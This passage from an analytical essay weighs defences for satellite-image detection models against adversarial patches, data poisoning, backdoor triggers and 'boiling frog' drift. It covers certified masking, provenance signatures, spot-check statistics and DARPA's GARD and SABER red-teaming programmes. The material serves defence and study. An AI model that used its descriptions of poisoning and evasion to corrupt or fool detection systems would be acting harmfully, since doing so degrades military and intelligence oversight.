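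The guaranteed performance is still modest. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) certifies software that lists the objects in ordinary photographs against any patch covering up to 2% of the picture. When the software has to find at least half of the objects, the method guarantees that about 51% of the software's reports are right. When it has to find three quarters, the figure drops to 23%.

Masking is harder in overhead images because the objects are small. In a satellite image of 640 by 640 pixels, with each pixel covering 30 centimetres, a patch limited to two per cent of the area can be a square 27 metres wide. A mask large enough to cover that patch can also cover the entire launcher. The defender can use smaller masks, but the guarantee no longer holds against larger patches. Wang and colleagues describe certified defences for object detectors as rare, and say that a leading one, ObjectSeeker, fails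 against large or multiple patches.

### Secrecy and spare models

Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping model settings and training data secret because an opponent must then spend time and money to obtain each missing piece of information. But their white-box attack lowered accuracy by 65 percentage points, and secrecy reduced that loss by only 10 points. Secrecy does not protect against decoys or false radar echoes, and it keeps out allies and independent researchers who might find weaknesses.

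If an opponent steals the model, the defender could replace it with a spare. Zhang and colleagues tested this by dividing the training data into three parts and training a separate model on each. Under a black-box attack, a model trained on all the data was right 18% of the time. The three smaller-data models were each right only 10% to 12% of the time, because they had less training data.

The spares are still slightly better than keeping a stolen model, which was right 8% of the time. If the probability of theft is $s$, and the defender notices a theft and switches at once, a single model averages $18-10s$ per cent accuracy under attack and the spares average about 11%. The spares are therefore better only if $s$ exceeds 0.7. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend them only where a white-box attack is very likely. All these accuracies are close to the 10% expected from guessing, so neither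 choice would give the defender a usable classifier.

A defender could also train all the spares on all the data and vary their designs. That would avoid the loss of accuracy, but any poisoned images would affect every spare.

Another defence scrambles the pixels in a secret order before they reach the model. This makes the opponent's computed patterns much less effective, even if he knows a lot about the model. Scrambling also destroys the local shapes that models use to recognise objects, and it cut accuracy on ordinary images by 20%. Zhang and colleagues prefer to copy each image at several sizes and run a separate model on each copy, since a patch that works at one scale tends to fail at others. They did not report a test of this. The method multiplies the computing work, and every extra model can add false alarms.

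### Records of where data came from

In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain jointly issued guidance on AI data security. According to ExecutiveGov, the guidance recommends checking the origin of data during collection and controlling its quality. The guidance also advises developers to sign data digitally and use cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single pixel in an image changes the code. A signature links the code to whoever vouched for the file.

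If a satellite company signs each image when it arrives from orbit, an intruder who later blends a backdoor trigger into the archive cannot produce a matching signature, and the customer's software rejects the altered files. Hashes also help with public collections such as LAION, which consists of links to pictures on other people's websites. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could buy expired domain names from such a list and put new pictures there. Checking each picture against a hash recorded when the list was made exposes the switch, but it also rejects pictures that a website has merely resized, so the developer loses good data.

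A signature proves who supplied the data and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the content is true. If a dishonest labeller calls a launcher a lorry and signs the label, the signature will still be valid. It will also be valid on a genuine photograph of a decoy, or on two years of genuine photographs of launchers that an adversary parked on gravel to skew the training data.

*Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020), a paper from an American defence and intelligence working group, calls for a chain of custody for labels as well as images. This would not stop a dishonest labeller, but once the labeller was caught, the defender could find every label that person had signed and retrain the model without them. Without such records, the defender might have to distrust the whole dataset.

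Detecting poisoned data directly is harder. Hershkovitz writes that screening tools struggle to detect poisoned samples designed to look valid, that audits of finished models are expensive and can miss small faults, and that methods for removing a fault after training are immature. He concludes that no single layer of defence can reliably prevent poisoning. An agency should know where its data came from and how much confidence it deserves, and have a plan in case that confidence proves misplaced. Requiring strict records would exclude much useful material that has none, especially older imagery and anything from the web.

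### Models that show their reasons

If software showed which part of an image led to its label, a reviewer could spot an absurd reason even when the label was plausible. Danks objected in IEEE Spectrum that requiring models to be explainable may limit their performance. The most accurate image models combine millions of numbers in ways that nobody can follow, and a rule against them might force a military to use less accurate ones.

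Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputed the general belief behind this objection in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. She distinguishes a model people can understand from an explanation added afterwards to a model they cannot. The explanation is only an approximation, and if it always matched the original model, nobody would need the original. She also denies that understandable models must be less accurate. For many problems, a large number of different models perform about equally well, and some are likely to be simple. Her best-known example is from criminal justice, where a few short rules using age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial scoring system.

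That example uses a small table of meaningful facts, whereas the individual pixels in a satellite image mean nothing on their own. Rudin's stronger evidence for images is a network she helped develop, which identifies a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of birds in the training pictures. It was nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. An analyst could check a similar network's comparison of a vehicle's cab with cabs in known images of launchers.

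Danks says that a requirement may reduce performance and Rudin says that it need not, so both can be right, depending on the task. A defender could find out which is true for launchers by training both kinds of model on the same overhead images. But readable reasons do not make a model resistant to attack. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that small changes to an image could make a network of the bird-comparing kind match parts that look nothing alike to a person. An explanation also helps only if someone reads it, and nobody reads the explanation for a tile that the software has rejected.

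### A second model or a separate feed

Running a second detector on the same images can return some of the tiles the first one rejected to human reviewers. Suppose the first detector misses 50 of the 100 launchers, five through ordinary error and 45 because of the opponent's printed pattern. A second detector with the same ordinary error rates, but independent errors, finds about 47 of the 50 if the pattern does not affect it. If the pattern also hides 80% of the 45 from the second detector, it finds only about 13. In either case, it adds about 1,000 false alarms a day, which take about 33 hours to review.

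Comparing detectors is therefore most useful when they share neither training data nor design. A separate sensor offers more protection, but someone has to buy it, operate it and resolve disagreements between the sensors.

Comparing a model with an old copy of itself takes fewer resources. If a newly retrained detector misses vehicles that last year's version finds in the same images, developers have reason to inspect the new training data. Shipp and colleagues describe why the old copy must stay unchanged. Software that detects unusual events and keeps learning from live data is open to a "boiling frog" attack, in which an opponent makes the data slightly stranger each week until the software classifies the strange behaviour as normal. A frozen copy would still flag it. But as equipment and seasons change, the frozen copy's results will also differ from the newer model's for harmless reasons.

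### What random spot checks can find

Random checks need no second model or theory about what the opponent is doing. In the example of a million image tiles, the software rejects 998,905, and a person needs about ten seconds to check each one. The result of random checks depends almost entirely on how common the problem is.

Suppose that a fault affects 1% of the rejected tiles, such as blurring from a damaged sensor. If the checker recognises the fault whenever it appears, the chance of finding it at least once in $n$ random checks is

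$$1-0.99^n .$$

This reaches 95% at $n=299$, so about 300 checks, or 50 minutes of work, are enough. The size of the collection hardly matters.

Now suppose that the problem is the five launchers that the detector normally misses. With $N=998{,}905$ rejected tiles, the chance of finding at least one is close to

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{n}{N}\Big)^5 .$$

With 10,000 checks, which take almost 28 hours, the chance is 5%. To reach 95%, the checkers must open about 450,000 tiles, which takes 1,250 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 156 people.

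Both results assume that the checker never misses a fault or launcher that is present. If the checker recognises the problem only 60% of the time, the common fault takes about 500 checks instead of 300, and the five launchers take about 750,000 instead of 450,000. A well-made camouflage net can also hide a launcher from the checker, in which case more checks will not find it.

Spot checks work better as a warning of a large attack. If the opponent's pattern raises the number of missed launchers from five to 50 a day, 10,000 daily checks have about a 40% chance of finding at least one on the first day and a 97% chance within a week. A single find is weak evidence of an attack, since the detector misses some launchers anyway. Over a week, the checkers would expect to find 0.35 missed launchers without an attack and 3.5 with one, and the chance of finding three or more would rise from about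 0.6% to 68%. Four people on eight-hour shifts could do this work, but it would give useful warning only if the opponent hides many launchers and not just the one that matters.

### Testing under field conditions

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run two programmes on attacks against AI. The earlier one, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), aimed to find defences that work against broad categories of attack. DARPA's *GARD* page lists the programme's products, including a platform for testing defences called Armory, a software toolbox, and a set of photographs of real printed patches. In December 2021, DARPA announced the public release of testing tools and data (DARPA, 2021). Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had given some of them to the Pentagon's AI office (DefenseScoop, 2024).

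GARD thus left useful tools, but DARPA's page gives no scores for how well the defences worked. At least one test also did not closely match field conditions. According to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), GARD's seventh evaluation digitally pasted patches into images from a driving simulator. The paper's own tests placed the patches inside the simulated scene, where weather and nearby objects change how they look.

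The later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), starts from this weakness. DARPA says on its *SABER* page that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month effort to build a red team, a group that attacks the military's own systems as an opponent would. Proposals were due in May 2025, so the work will probably run into 2027.

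According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, after four months of planning the team attacks unmanned ground vehicles in four exercises over nine months, then repeats the process with drones and writes up its methods. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, told SIGNAL Media that research had concentrated too much on the model and neglected sensors, data links and the surroundings. Shipp and colleagues, including Bastian, had made nearly the same complaint in 2020.

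DARPA's pages state SABER's aims but report no results. Even good results would cover only part of the problem, because the programme tests autonomous vehicles, not the analysis of satellite images or the language models that write intelligence summaries. Testers can also see at once that an attack has worked when a vehicle drives into a ditch, whereas to test surveillance software they would have to know where every launcher was and count the ones that never appeared on the map.

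In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office that oversees such testing, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which is one of SABER's partners. The order reduced its staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, from an earlier total that MIT Technology Review put at 94. Hegseth argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. The armed services do carry out most tests themselves, but the office exists to give Congress and the defence secretary a judgement independent of the services that want to buy the equipment.

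The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the Pentagon to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security that covers threats such as model tampering and hidden instructions in text. The act also called for security requirements for companies that supply military AI, including protection against data poisoning. These provisions mainly concern the security of the software and its supply chain. A printed sheet could still fool a detector from a company that had perfectly protected its data and computers.

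The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says that safety-critical uses "should" involve systems that resist attacks and raise an alert when they detect one. This is a policy statement and, unlike the act, creates no legal duty, though ExecutiveGov also writes that the plan mandates robust AI for national security.

### How fast a defender recovers

Since no defence stops every attack, Zhang and colleagues compare AI with electronic warfare in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radar and radio. The advantage went to the side that more quickly recognised when a device no longer worked, withdrew it and replaced it.

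For the same steps with AI, they estimate that it takes roughly days to weeks to develop a software fix or a new tactic, hours to install the fix, and weeks to train people to work differently. They don't estimate how long it takes to notice the attack, because that depends on luck, how often people make spot checks, and statistical alerts.

The wartime comparison makes this last step look easier than it is. In July 1943 British bombers over Hamburg dropped strips of metal foil that filled German radar screens with false echoes. The operators could see at once that something was wrong, though they could not fix it that night. An attack that hides real aircraft or launchers gives no such sign, because the operator sees only a clear sky on the radar or a detector report of an empty wood. Decoys are also easier to learn from than hidden launchers, since every false alarm a reviewer rejects becomes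 a training example.

If an opponent's pattern works for 60 days before anyone notices and the repair takes another five, cutting the repair to one day reduces exposure from 65 days to 61. Halving the time to notice reduces it to 35. Spending on faster updates therefore achieves little until the defender also pays for spot checks, comparison feeds or people who watch for odd changes in the results.

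Zhang and colleagues say that retraining a detector against a known example is often trivial, so an attack may work only until the defender discovers it. An opponent who has painted a pattern the size of a football field is unlikely to repaint it every few days. Printing a new roof sheet is much cheaper, and a detector retrained on the old sheet may still miss the new one.

The old errors also stay on the map after the detector is repaired. Staff have to run the repaired version over the stored images from those 65 days, find the launchers that the earlier version missed, and tell every headquarters that treated those places as empty.
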